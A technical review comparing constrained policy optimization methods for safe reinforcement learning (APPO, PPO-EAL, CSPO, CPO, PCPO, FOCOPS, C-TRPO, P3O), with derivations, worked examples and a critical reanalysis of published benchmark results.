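An augmented Lagrangian keeps the learned multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one in their method, APPO. They first turn the limit into an equation by adding a slack variable $s\ge0$, so that $g+s=0$, where $g$ is the predicted excess. They then add $\lambda(g+s)+\frac{\sigma}{2}(g+s)^2$ to the reward loss, with a penalty factor $\sigma$. The best slack is $s=\max(0,-g-\lambda/\sigma)$, and substituting it leaves

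$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}+g\Big)^2-\frac{\lambda^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

The weight on the cost gradient is therefore $\max(0,\lambda+\sigma g)$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma=10$, the weight is zero until the cost comes within 0.1 of the limit, 1 at the limit, and 2 when the cost exceeds the limit by 0.1. In the one-state problem, combining the multiplier with the quadratic penalty makes $p=0.2$ the unique best policy at a finite $\sigma$, which neither can do alone.

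If the multiplier $\lambda$ is wrong, the policy settles where $\lambda+\sigma g=\lambda^*$, so it exceeds the constraint by $g=(\lambda^*-\lambda)/\sigma$. APPO's multiplier update then adds $\sigma g$ to $\lambda$, which brings it to $\lambda^*$. For example, with $\lambda=0$ and $\sigma=10$, the agent settles at $p=0.3$, where $g=0.1$. The update raises $\lambda$ to $10\times0.1=1$, and the next policy has $p=0.2$.

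This ideal case requires the policy to finish training between multiplier updates, but APPO updates $\lambda$ after every minibatch. Belouadah and colleagues warn that using the same factor for both the penalty and the multiplier step can make the multiplier grow too fast and oscillate.

Dai and colleagues also increase $\sigma$ during training whenever a measure of the violation exceeds $1/\sigma$. Near the optimum, with one constraint, this means increasing $\sigma$ while $\lambda$ is wrong by more than about 1. Whether an error of 1 is large depends on the units of reward and cost, so the designer must still consider scale. The printed training loss subtracts the measured excess where the derivation adds it. This is presumably a misprint, because the penalty would otherwise weaken as the violation grew.

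### PPO-EAL: the quadratic term above the limit only

*PPO-EAL* uses a simpler formula. Its policy maximizes

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)-\frac{\beta}{2}\max\big(0,J_C(\pi)-d\big)^2,$$

so the weight on cost is $\lambda$ below the limit and $\lambda+\beta(J_C-d)$ above it. The algorithm updates $\lambda$ once per batch, before the policy steps, and holds it fixed while they run.

The paper treats this objective as equivalent to the slack-variable form, but the two differ when the cost is below the limit. In the one-state problem with $\lambda=1.1$ and a penalty factor of 10, APPO's objective has its optimum at $p=0.19$, while PPO-EAL's has it at $p=0$ because its weight on the cost doesn't shrink as the cost falls. At exactly $\lambda=1$, every $p$ from 0 to 0.2 is optimal for PPO-EAL. This contradicts its exactness theorem, under which any feasible stationary point of the objective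 must be a KKT point of the constrained problem. The policy $p=0.1$ is feasible and stationary, but raising $p$ would earn more reward while staying within the limit. Training can still work because $\lambda$ keeps changing, but the theorem doesn't explain this.

The momentum version, PPO-EAL-m, updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda(J_C(\pi_k)-d)+k_d\,(J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\big).$$

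The paper calls $k_d$ a derivative gain, but $\lambda$ accumulates these changes in cost, which sum to the current cost minus the first one. As long as $\lambda$ stays above zero, the new term therefore contributes $k_d$ times the current cost plus a constant, which makes it the same as Stooke and colleagues' proportional term.

The evidence for the extra term is modest. On a four-legged robot, the limit allowed 5 torque violations per 100,000 samples. Over five random seeds, the average was 8.4 without the extra term and 4.2 with it. The number of seeds that clearly failed to meet the robot's three limits fell only from three to two. The printed update formulas also give the reward term the wrong sign and mistakenly omit the measured excess from the clipped cost term.

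### CSPO: allowing for the steepness of the cost

All of these corrections ignore how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy. Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization), starts from the smallest parameter change that would bring an infeasible policy back to the limit. To first order this means solving

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\;\tfrac12\|\Delta\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta_k)+\nabla g(\theta_k)^\top\Delta\theta=0.$$

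The shortest route runs straight down the cost gradient, so $\Delta\theta=-\nu\nabla g$ for some number $\nu$. Inserting this into the condition gives $\nu=g/\|\nabla g\|^2$. Because the gradient estimates are noisy, CSPO aims to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the violation:

$$\Delta\theta=-\alpha\,\frac{g(\theta_k)}{\|\nabla g(\theta_k)\|^2}\,\nabla g(\theta_k).$$

Instead of taking this step directly, CSPO adds a penalty with the same gradient,

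$$q_k(\theta)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\,w_k\max(0,g(\theta))^2,\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{\|\nabla g(\theta_k)\|^2+\varepsilon},$$

and keeps an ordinary Lagrange multiplier beside it. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The effective multiplier is then $\lambda+\alpha w_k\max(0,g)$.

With a violation of 10 and $\alpha=0.3$, the extra weight is 0.12 when the cost gradient has length 5, but 12 when it has length 0.5. The flatter cost surface gets a hundred times the weight, which would overshoot on the steeper one. With a step size of 1, each correction removes 30% of the violation to first order. Actual training uses much smaller steps and an optimizer that rescales gradients, so $\alpha$ still controls the strength of the correction but no longer equals the fraction of the violation removed.

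The correction and its gradient are zero for every feasible policy, so CSPO has the same KKT solutions as the constrained problem for any $\alpha$. However, a small enough step is certain to reduce a constraint violation only if the violation exceeds roughly $G_RG_g/\alpha$, where $G_R$ and $G_g$ are upper bounds on the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. For smaller violations, the reward gradient may outweigh the correction, and the step may not reduce the violation.

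Dividing by a squared gradient is also risky when costs are rare, because a batch with few costly events can produce a tiny gradient estimate and therefore a huge weight $w_k$. The implementation therefore clips $w_k$ to a fixed range and averages it over updates. Belouadah and colleagues list noisy cost gradients as a limitation.

### Measuring recovery

To compare how methods behave after breaking the limit, Belouadah and colleagues define three measures:

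- Violation frequency is the share of training epochs with a cost above the limit, ignoring the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

On all nine of their tasks, PPO-Lagrangian took longer to recover than CSPO. Mean times to safety on four of them were:

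| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

PID control recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks. APPO recovered faster on eight and about as fast on the ninth. Responding immediately to the excess thus seems to shorten violations, as the spring equation predicts. It is less clear that CSPO's scaling helps, because APPO, which lacks it, recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

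Belouadah and colleagues explain the slower cases by splitting CSPO's violations according to the steepness of the cost. On Humanoid, recovery took 2.3 epochs in flat regions and 6.2 in steep ones. That matches CSPO's design, which corrects more gently where the cost is steep. But they don't report the same split for other methods, so steep regions could be harder for every method.

The measures have weaknesses. Mean time to safety falls when a method adds many brief violations. For example, one violation of 20 epochs and nineteen of one epoch average about 2 epochs. On Ant, APPO recovered three times as fast as PPO-Lagrangian but had more violations, 139 against 122. Violation frequency favours methods that stay well below the limit, because noise will often push a policy at the limit over it. The reward ratio is misleading when returns are near zero or negative. An improvement from −2 to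 −1 gives a ratio of 0.5, the same as a halving of a positive return. This matters on CarButton, where the PID method's final return was negative. The table of recovery times also omits P3O, so it does not directly test whether a hinge recovers faster than a multiplier.

### Comparing the weights

The effective multiplier puts all these methods on one scale. Let $x=J_C-d$ be the current excess.

| Method | Weight above the limit | Weight below the limit | Main settings |
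|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | $\kappa$ | 0 | $\kappa$ |
| PPO-Lagrangian | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | Starting $\lambda$, $\eta_\lambda$ |
| PID multiplier | Current, summed and rising excess | Same formula, never below 0 | $K_P$, $K_I$, $K_D$ |
| APPO | $\lambda+\sigma x$ | $\max(0,\lambda+\sigma x)$ | Starting $\lambda$ and $\sigma$, growth rate of $\sigma$ |
| PPO-EAL | $\lambda+\beta x$ | $\lambda$ | Starting $\lambda$, $\eta_\lambda$, $\beta$ |
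| CSPO | $\lambda+\alpha x/\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$ | $\lambda$ | Starting $\lambda$, $\eta_\lambda$, $\alpha$ |

P3O has the fewest settings, trains no second variable and responds without delay. However, it gives small and large violations the same weight, which the methods with a term in $x$ avoid.

A multiplier has an advantage when the cost estimates are noisy. It stops drifting only when the measured excess averages zero, so as long as $\lambda$ stays above zero, the average cost over a long run equals the limit. Under the same noise, a hinge with a large $\kappa$ settles below the limit and loses reward. However, the multiplier's final policy can have a cost far from the average, depending on when training stops. In the undamped one-state run, the cost averages 0.2 over a full cycle, but the final policy could have any cost between 0 and 0.4.

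Both approaches require tuning, but the consequences of a mistake differ. Zhang and colleagues object that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Belouadah and colleagues found the same for PPO-Lagrangian, which was often too cautious with a large starting value and could violate the constraint for long periods with a small one. CSPO was less sensitive, though a starting value of 0.1 left part of its cost budget unused. The starting value and learning rate affect how training approaches the optimum, while a $\kappa$ below $\lambda^*$ changes the optimum itself. The difference is smaller in theory, because the convergence analyses of CSPO and PPO-EAL confine $\lambda$ to a bounded range that has to include $\lambda^*$, so they also assume an upper bound on $\lambda^*$.

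When no policy can meet the limit, a multiplier keeps growing, which pushes the agent to reduce the violation but delays its response if the limit is later raised. Suppose again that the slow action has a cost of 0.3 and the limit is 0.2. With a hinge and $\kappa$ below 1.43, the agent always goes fast. A multiplier with $\eta_\lambda=1$ grows by at least 0.1 per update, so it eventually forces the agent to go slow, and the designer can tell from its endless growth that something is wrong. But after 100 updates it is at least 10. If the designer then raises the limit to 0.4, the agent earns nothing while the multiplier falls to the new $\lambda^*$ of 1.43, which takes at least 86 more updates. A hinge would respond to the new limit at the next update.

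## How does a penalty compare with CPO and other trust-region methods?

A trust-region method keeps the cost limit as a constraint and solves a small constrained problem at every update. CPO, from Achiam and colleagues, is the standard example, and P3O was meant to improve on it. Zhang and colleagues criticize CPO and related methods for introducing approximation errors, inverting a huge matrix, being awkward to use with several constraints, and needing a special procedure when the policy starts above the limit. How much each criticism matters depends on how CPO computes an update.

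### CPO's update

CPO looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb A_R(\pi)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad \mathbb A_C(\pi)\le d-J_C(\pi_k),\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

Here $\mathbb A_R(\pi)$ and $\mathbb A_C(\pi)$ are the changes in the reward and cost returns that the surrogates predict for the new policy, and $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence. Like P3O, CPO uses states sampled from the old policy. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that always satisfies the true limit. It adds a safety margin to the predicted cost, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. CPO leaves out this margin because, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, it is large enough to make the steps tiny.

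For a neural network even this problem is too hard to solve directly, so CPO approximates it. Let $x$ be the change in the network's parameters, $g$ and $b$ the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ the current excess. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, so its leading term is quadratic. With $H$ as its matrix of second derivatives, known as the Fisher information matrix, the problem becomes

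$$\max_x\;g^\top x\quad\text{s.t.}\quad c+b^\top x\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta .$$

This problem is convex, and its solution has the form

$$x=\frac1\mu H^{-1}(g-\lambda b),$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier of the cost limit and $\mu$ that of the trust region. CPO finds the two multipliers by solving the dual problem, which has only two unknowns however large the network is. With a single cost there is an explicit formula. Let $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^\top H^{-1}b$. If both limits bind, then

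$$x=-\frac cs H^{-1}b+\frac1\mu\Big(H^{-1}g-\frac rs H^{-1}b\Big),\qquad \mu=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}} .$$

The first term moves the policy to the cost limit by the shortest route, measured by KL divergence. The second moves it along the limit in the direction that gains the most reward, up to the edge of the trust region.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters. Reward rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 4 per unit of the second, cost rises by 1 per unit of the first only, and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.5.

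| Excess cost before | Step | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Predicted excess after | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 0 | (0, 0.5) | 3 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 0.3 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 6 | 0 | +0.7 |
| 0.6 | (−0.5, 0) | None | 0.1 | −1.5 |

CPO recomputes $\lambda$ at every update, so it avoids the delay of a learned multiplier. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tests, a four-legged robot trained with a learned multiplier stayed roughly within its cost limit until about iteration 350. Then it learned to run, and the cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust.

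Replacing the cost constraint in this small convex problem with a hinge penalty gives the same solution as CPO whenever $\kappa$ exceeds that update's $\lambda$. With $\kappa=20$, the first three rows of the table would not change. P3O and CPO are therefore meant to make nearly the same update and differ mainly in how they compute it.

### Checking the step

The linear and quadratic approximations are accurate only for small steps, so CPO checks each proposed step with a backtracking line search. The search evaluates the surrogate cost and the KL divergence without the approximations, and shortens the step until both are within their limits.

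Suppose the one-state agent has $p=0.1$, its network outputs the log-odds of going fast, and $\delta=0.01$. The approximation predicts that a full step will raise $p$ to 0.142. The step would actually raise $p$ to 0.151, with a KL divergence of 0.013, which exceeds $\delta$, so the line search rejects it. A step four fifths as long gives $p=0.139$ and a divergence of 0.008, which passes.

The check uses the old policy's data, so it can't detect errors caused by a small sample or by using the old policy's states, as in the corridor example.

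### When the limit is out of reach

In the last row of the table, the excess is 0.6 but the trust region has a radius of only 0.5, so no permitted step can reach the limit. In general this happens when $c>0$ and $c^2/s>2\delta$. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the longest permitted step in the direction that lowers the cost fastest:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b .$$

A line search follows, as before. This direction is a natural choice because CPO's ordinary step approaches it as the limit moves towards the edge of the trust region.

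Recovery can take a while. With $\delta=0.01$, the one-state agent needs about a dozen updates to get from $p=0.9$ to the limit of 0.2.

### What the bound allows

Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy that solves CPO's surrogate problem satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The surrogate cost is within the limit by construction, so the last term only has to cover the error from using the old policy's states.

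As noted earlier, a bound of this form permits an excess of about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$ at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used, the multiple is about 5,600. If the cost at each step is 0 or 1, the discounted cost return can't exceed 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, so under a limit of 25 the bound rules out nothing unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.05. CPO does bound the worst-case violation at each update, as Tangri and Calliess say, but the bound is too loose to offer much protection.

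In all but one of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues supplemented the bound with cost shaping, which adds a margin to the cost itself. A second network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO adds this prediction, multiplied by a weight, to the cost. In their comparison, cost shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error.

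### Improving first and correcting afterwards

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update in two. Their method, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward within the trust region and ignores the cost. If the result exceeds the predicted cost limit, PCPO moves it to the nearest point that doesn't:

$$x=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}}\,H^{-1}g-\max\left(0,\;\frac{\sqrt{2\delta/q}\;r+c}{b^\top L^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b .$$

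The matrix $L$ determines what "nearest" means. It is either $H$, which measures distance by KL divergence, or the identity matrix, which measures ordinary distance between parameters.

In the two-parameter example, when the policy is exactly at the constraint limit, PCPO first steps to (0.3, 0.4) and then back to (0, 0.4). It gains 1.6 in reward, less than CPO's 2.0, because part of the trust region goes unused. With an excess of 0.6, PCPO steps to (−0.6, 0.4). This removes the predicted excess and loses 0.2 in reward, but the step is 0.72 long, well outside the trust region. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee when the policy is infeasible, because the bound then grows with the violation. When the policy is feasible, PCPO has the same bound as CPO.

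CPO's problem can remain feasible when the current policy violates the limit. For example, the policy in the table with an excess of 0.3 returns to the limit in one ordinary step. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that it becomes infeasible. They also report fewer violations for PCPO than for CPO, but they ran both methods with $\delta=0.0001$, a hundredth of the value in the CPO paper. This makes each of CPO's recovery steps about ten times shorter but doesn't limit PCPO's projection, so the comparison favours PCPO whenever the policy is well above the limit.

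The choice of projection also affects where training can stop. With the KL projection, PCPO stops at the cost limit only where $g$ is a multiple of $b$, which is the usual condition for a constrained optimum. With the ordinary distance, it stops where $H^{-1}g$ is a multiple of $b$, and more reward may still be available. For example, let $H$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 4, $g=(1,4)$ and $b=(1,1)$. The reward step points along (1, 1), and the projection cancels it, but moving along (−1, 1) would raise the reward without changing the cost. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary distance satisfied the constraints better, but the reward fluctuated more.

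### Solving for the policy before the network

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid the second-order calculation. Their method, FOCOPS, starts from CPO's surrogate problem but allows any policy, not just those the network can represent. If the current policy is feasible, the best update is

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)}{\mu}\right),$$

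where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actions become more likely if their reward advantage exceeds $\lambda$ times their cost advantage. The number $\mu$, which again belongs to the trust region, controls how far the probabilities move. For a one-state agent at $p=0.1$ with $\mu=1.5$, setting $\lambda=0$ gives $p=0.18$, $\lambda=1$ leaves $p$ unchanged, and $\lambda=2$ gives $p=0.05$.

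FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ by minimizing the KL divergence between them, averaged over the sampled states. The gradient for a state is

$$\nabla D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)-\frac1\mu\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_k}\left[\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\big(A_R-\lambda A_C\big)\right],$$

which needs only ordinary first-order training.

Computing the correct $\lambda$ and $\mu$ would require $Z(s)$ for every state, which is impractical in large problems. FOCOPS therefore fixes $\mu$ at a value found by search and adjusts $\lambda$ with the usual multiplier update. In practice, this makes it a Lagrangian method with a KL penalty, and it can suffer from the same lag. FOCOPS also drops a state from the gradient once the policy there has moved more than $\delta$ from the old one, which stops that state from contributing to further updates but doesn't reverse the move.

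CPO's bound holds for the ideal policy $\pi^*$. It doesn't automatically hold for the network that imitates it, or when $\lambda$ is wrong.

### Building the limit into the distance

C-TRPO, which Milosevic and colleagues developed before C3PO and described in *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), changes the shape of the trust region. It maximizes the reward surrogate subject to

$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)+\beta\,\big[-u-\ln(1-u)\big]\le\delta .$$

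Here $u$ is the share of the remaining cost budget that the update is predicted to use, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the barrier. The bracket is zero at $u = 0$ and grows without bound as $u$ approaches 1, so every policy in the trust region has a predicted cost below the limit.

With $\beta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, C-TRPO lets a one-state agent at $p=0.1$ move to about 0.113, whereas CPO would go to about 0.14. At $p=0.19$, C-TRPO allows only about 0.1913, while CPO would go straight to 0.2. The barrier moves closer to the limit as the policy does, so it slows the approach without changing the optimum.

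*Embedding Safety into RL* proves that this approach converges to the optimal safe policy in the limit of very small steps. It contrasts the approach with penalty and barrier methods, which it says introduce a bias. IPO's barrier does introduce one, but an exact hinge penalty, such as the one in C3PO, does not.

The barrier is infinite outside the feasible region, so C-TRPO also needs a recovery phase. Milosevic and colleagues write that this phase minimizes cost without regard to reward, and that the algorithm switches back to normal updates only after a delay. They give the recovery phase and the overhead of the second-order update as reasons for developing C3PO.

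### Does P3O make smaller errors?

Zhang and colleagues' first criticism of CPO is that its convex approximation causes errors large enough to leave the policy only nearly feasible. Zhang, Vuong and Ross list three sources of error in CPO: random sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximation of $H^{-1}$. P3O removes the last two because it takes gradient steps directly on the clipped surrogates. It still has sampling error and the error from using states collected under the old policy.

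P3O's bound on that last error uses a lemma from the CPO paper, and CPO's own bound also applies to some P3O updates. If a P3O update ends with no penalty and a KL divergence of at most $\delta$, its clipped cost estimate is within the limit. The surrogate cost is never above that estimate, so it is within the limit too, and CPO's bound applies without change.

CPO's line search checks that a step satisfies both the surrogate cost constraint and the trust region before accepting it. P3O's penalty only encourages a low predicted cost, and neither clipping nor the KL test guarantees that the policy stays inside the trust region. CPO therefore enforces its surrogate constraints more strictly, but P3O uses fewer approximations to compute its step.

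Zhang and colleagues found that CPO's cost stayed above the limit after training and suggested its approximations as a possible cause. Their settings could also have contributed. The ones listed for CPO don't include cost shaping, and the parameter that controls how far ahead the advantage estimates look is set to 0.97. Achiam and colleagues found that setting this parameter to 1 for the cost advantages led to unsafe steps on the more complex robots, while 0.92 and 0.5 both worked well, but they did not test 0.97.

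### Does CPO really invert a huge matrix?

The policy network in P3O's Circle experiments has about 96,000 parameters, so $H$ would have more than nine billion entries. Inverting a matrix that large would be impractical, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves $Hv=g$ by repeatedly improving a guess. Each round needs only the product of $H$ with one vector, which software can compute without storing $H$.

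As a rough illustration, suppose that $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ each take ten conjugate gradient rounds to compute, and that the product with $H$ in each round takes as much computation as two gradient calculations. A CPO update then takes about as much computation as 40 gradient steps, plus the line search. If P3O takes 40 steps on the same batch, the two methods need about the same amount of computation. P3O would need less if it took fewer steps or if CPO needed more conjugate gradient rounds.

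Neither the CPO paper nor the P3O paper reports running times. Belouadah and colleagues describe the matrix calculations as computationally demanding, and *Embedding Safety into RL* claims that C-TRPO needs little more computation than TRPO and no more than CPO. These papers don't establish how long an update takes with each method.

The complaint is better supported when it concerns programming effort. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian but more complex to implement. P3O needs only a few extra lines in an existing PPO program.

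### Several constraints

CPO's explicit formula works for one cost. With $m$ costs, the dual problem needs a numerical solver, but it is still small, with $m+1$ unknowns regardless of the network's size. Five costs would mean six unknowns and six conjugate gradient solutions, compared with two solutions for one cost. This is more work than adding a hinge to a loss, but still manageable.

The main difficulty is recovery, because Achiam and colleagues define CPO's recovery step for a single cost. When a policy exceeds several limits and can't meet them all in one step, the designer has to decide which cost to reduce first or how to combine them. P3O combines them automatically by summing their hinge penalties, though not always in the way a designer would want.

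PCPO can handle several constraints by projecting onto each limit in turn, and FOCOPS can do so by giving each cost its own multiplier. Zhang and colleagues say that FOCOPS's solution becomes less straightforward as constraints are added, but Zhang, Vuong and Ross describe the extension as a similar argument with more multipliers.

### Starting above the limit

Zhang and colleagues also argue that CPO wastes data because it needs extra interactions with the environment to recover from an infeasible start. P3O doesn't need a separate recovery rule, but it needs those interactions too. In their experiments, both methods had the same KL limit, so neither could change its policy much more than the other on one batch of data.

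P3O can lose less reward than CPO when reducing a constraint violation. In the two-parameter example with an excess of 0.6, CPO's recovery step leaves a predicted excess of 0.1 and loses 1.5 in reward. A hinge penalty with $\kappa=20$ in the same trust region gives the step (−0.487, 0.115), which leaves a predicted excess of 0.113 and loses 1.0 in reward. The reward gradient is small, but it tilts the step in a direction that loses less reward. When reward and cost depend on the policy in exactly the same way, as in the one-state problem, no such direction exists and both methods take about a dozen updates.

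### What each method guarantees

The table below assumes exact averages. In real training, every method estimates the current cost from a limited batch, so all the guarantees are weaker.

| Method | Cost after one update | Where training should end | Main weakness in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | CPO's bound, if the update ends with no penalty and within the KL limit | At the constrained optimum, if the problem has no duality gap and $\kappa>\lambda^*$ | Encourages both conditions but enforces neither |
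| CPO | The limit plus a large error term | Where the reward and cost gradients balance | Ignores reward during recovery |
| PCPO | CPO's bound from a feasible policy, a looser one otherwise | As for CPO with the KL projection; possibly too early with the other | Can leave the trust region when infeasible |
| FOCOPS | CPO's bound, but only for the ideal policy | Where the multiplier settles | The multiplier can lag behind the cost |
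| C-TRPO | CPO's bound, with the predicted cost strictly below the limit | At the optimal safe policy, for very small steps | Slow near the limit, and needs a recovery phase |

CPO and C-TRPO are better designed than P3O for safe exploration because they check or restrict the predicted cost before each update. This advantage matters less relative to P3O's simplicity if only the final policy has to be safe.

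None of these methods is enough for a machine that could injure someone while it learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a Lagrangian method cannot replace a hard safety filter, which checks or corrects each action before the machine carries it out. The same caution applies to CPO and P3O, since both limit an estimated average cost.

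## What do the benchmark results show?

In published tests on simulated running tasks, P3O does about as well as other safe methods. On two navigation tasks in one detailed comparison, it learned almost nothing. Neither finding is secure, because the same algorithm can score more than twice as high in one paper as in another, and most comparisons come from researchers proposing their own methods.

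### The 2022 tests

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on two tasks. AntCircle is the Circle task with a four-legged robot. The circle has a radius of 10, and each step beyond a line 3 units from the centre costs 1, so the limit of 50 allows this for 5% of a 1,000-step episode. PointGather is the Gather task with a simple point-shaped agent. Each method had five training runs per task, of ten million steps each. The averages, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

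| | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle reward | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 232.1 ± 19.9 |
| AntCircle cost (limit 50) | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 34.5 ± 11.2 |
| PointGather reward | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 3.14 ± 0.79 |
| PointGather cost (limit 0.5) | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

P3O earned the most reward on both tasks. CPO earned less and also had higher costs.

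The percentage gains that Zhang and colleagues state in their text roughly match the difference in reward divided by P3O's own score, not by the rival's score, as is usual.

| P3O compared with | Stated gain | Difference as a share of the rival's score | Difference as a share of P3O's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, AntCircle | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, AntCircle | 24% | 34% | 25% |
| FOCOPS, AntCircle | 9% | 9% | 9% |
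| CPO, PointGather | 34% | 47% | 32% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGather | 23% | 31% | 24% |
| FOCOPS, PointGather | 31% | 46% | 31% |

The text therefore mostly understates P3O's lead, so the discrepancy is probably a slip and not an attempt to flatter the method.

Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate P3O's safety when they write that it satisfies the hard constraint. Its average cost on PointGather was 0.51, against a limit of 0.5. The excess is far smaller than the uncertainty, but if only methods with an average cost within the limit were eligible, P3O would be excluded and PPO-Lagrangian would win on this task.

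The intervals are also too narrow because they use the normal distribution, which doesn't account for there being only five runs. Using a t distribution makes each interval about 40% wider. With these wider intervals, P3O's leads over FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian on AntCircle are not statistically significant, and its lead over CPO is barely significant. All three of its leads on PointGather remain significant.

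PointGather is an unusual test of a constraint because its reward already subtracts 1 for each bomb the agent hits. Zhang and colleagues note that this discourages even an unconstrained PPO agent from hitting bombs, though not enough to meet the limit. Adding the subtracted points back shows that P3O collected about 5.1 of the 8 apples per episode, compared with 3.7 to 4.0 for the other methods. P3O's higher reward on this task therefore comes mainly from collecting more apples.

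PPO-Lagrangian used only about half of its cost budget on AntCircle, which suggests that its multiplier was too large and may explain its poor performance. Zhang and colleagues started the multiplier at 1, a thousand times the value Belouadah and colleagues later used, and report no runs with a smaller starting value.

The P3O tests with several costs and several agents include no other safe method. The navigation test compares P3O with unconstrained PPO and with versions of P3O that had only one of the two limits. Each one-limit version met its own limit but broke the other, while the full version met both but had a lower return. In the multi-agent test, the only outside comparison was an unconstrained method. These tests show that P3O can handle such problems, but not that it handles them better than a Lagrangian or trust-region method would.

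### P3O on Safety Gymnasium

Later papers mostly use Safety Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. Milosevic and colleagues trained P3O and several other methods on eight of its tasks, with five runs of ten million steps each, and measured the final policy. In the table below, costs are in brackets, and the last column gives the highest reward among the methods whose average cost met the limit.

| Task | PPO without a limit | P3O | Best within the limit |
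|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,402 (887) | 3,122 (21.2) | P3O |
| HalfCheetah | 6,583 (976) | 3,020 (27.0) | PPO-Lagrangian, 3,033 (23.2) |
| Humanoid | 6,138 (783) | 5,492 (4.2) | PID multiplier, 5,877 (20.3) |
| Hopper | 1,810 (435) | 1,633 (14.6) | C3PO, 1,674 (9.9) |
| CarButton | 18.2 (378) | 0.2 (40.9) | PID multiplier, −1.2 (23.8) |
| PointGoal | 26.6 (50.7) | 5.7 (17.1) | C-TRPO, 19.3 (23.3) |
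| RacecarCircle | 40.8 (200) | 0.9 (13.1) | CPO, 29.8 (23.1) |
| PointPush | 0.9 (42.9) | 0.7 (14.1) | C3PO, 4.5 (20.2) |

The first four tasks are locomotion tasks, in which a robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost when it runs too fast. P3O had the best reward within the cost limit on Ant and came within 7% of the best on Humanoid and Hopper. On HalfCheetah, it nearly matched the best reward but slightly exceeded the limit.

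However, these tasks don't separate the methods very clearly. On Ant, every safe method earned between 3,019 and 3,269. Reward and cost both depend on speed, so a method does well once it has learned to run just below the permitted speed. Small differences in cost can then decide which method counts as the best. CPO earned 3,106 on Ant, almost as much as P3O, but its average cost was 25.1, so the rule excluded it for exceeding the limit by 0.1.

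The differences are much larger on the navigation tasks and RacecarCircle. On PointGoal, CPO earned a reward of 20.4 and P3O earned 5.7, but CPO's cost of 28.2 exceeded the limit. On RacecarCircle, CPO earned 29.8 while staying within the limit, and P3O earned 0.9.

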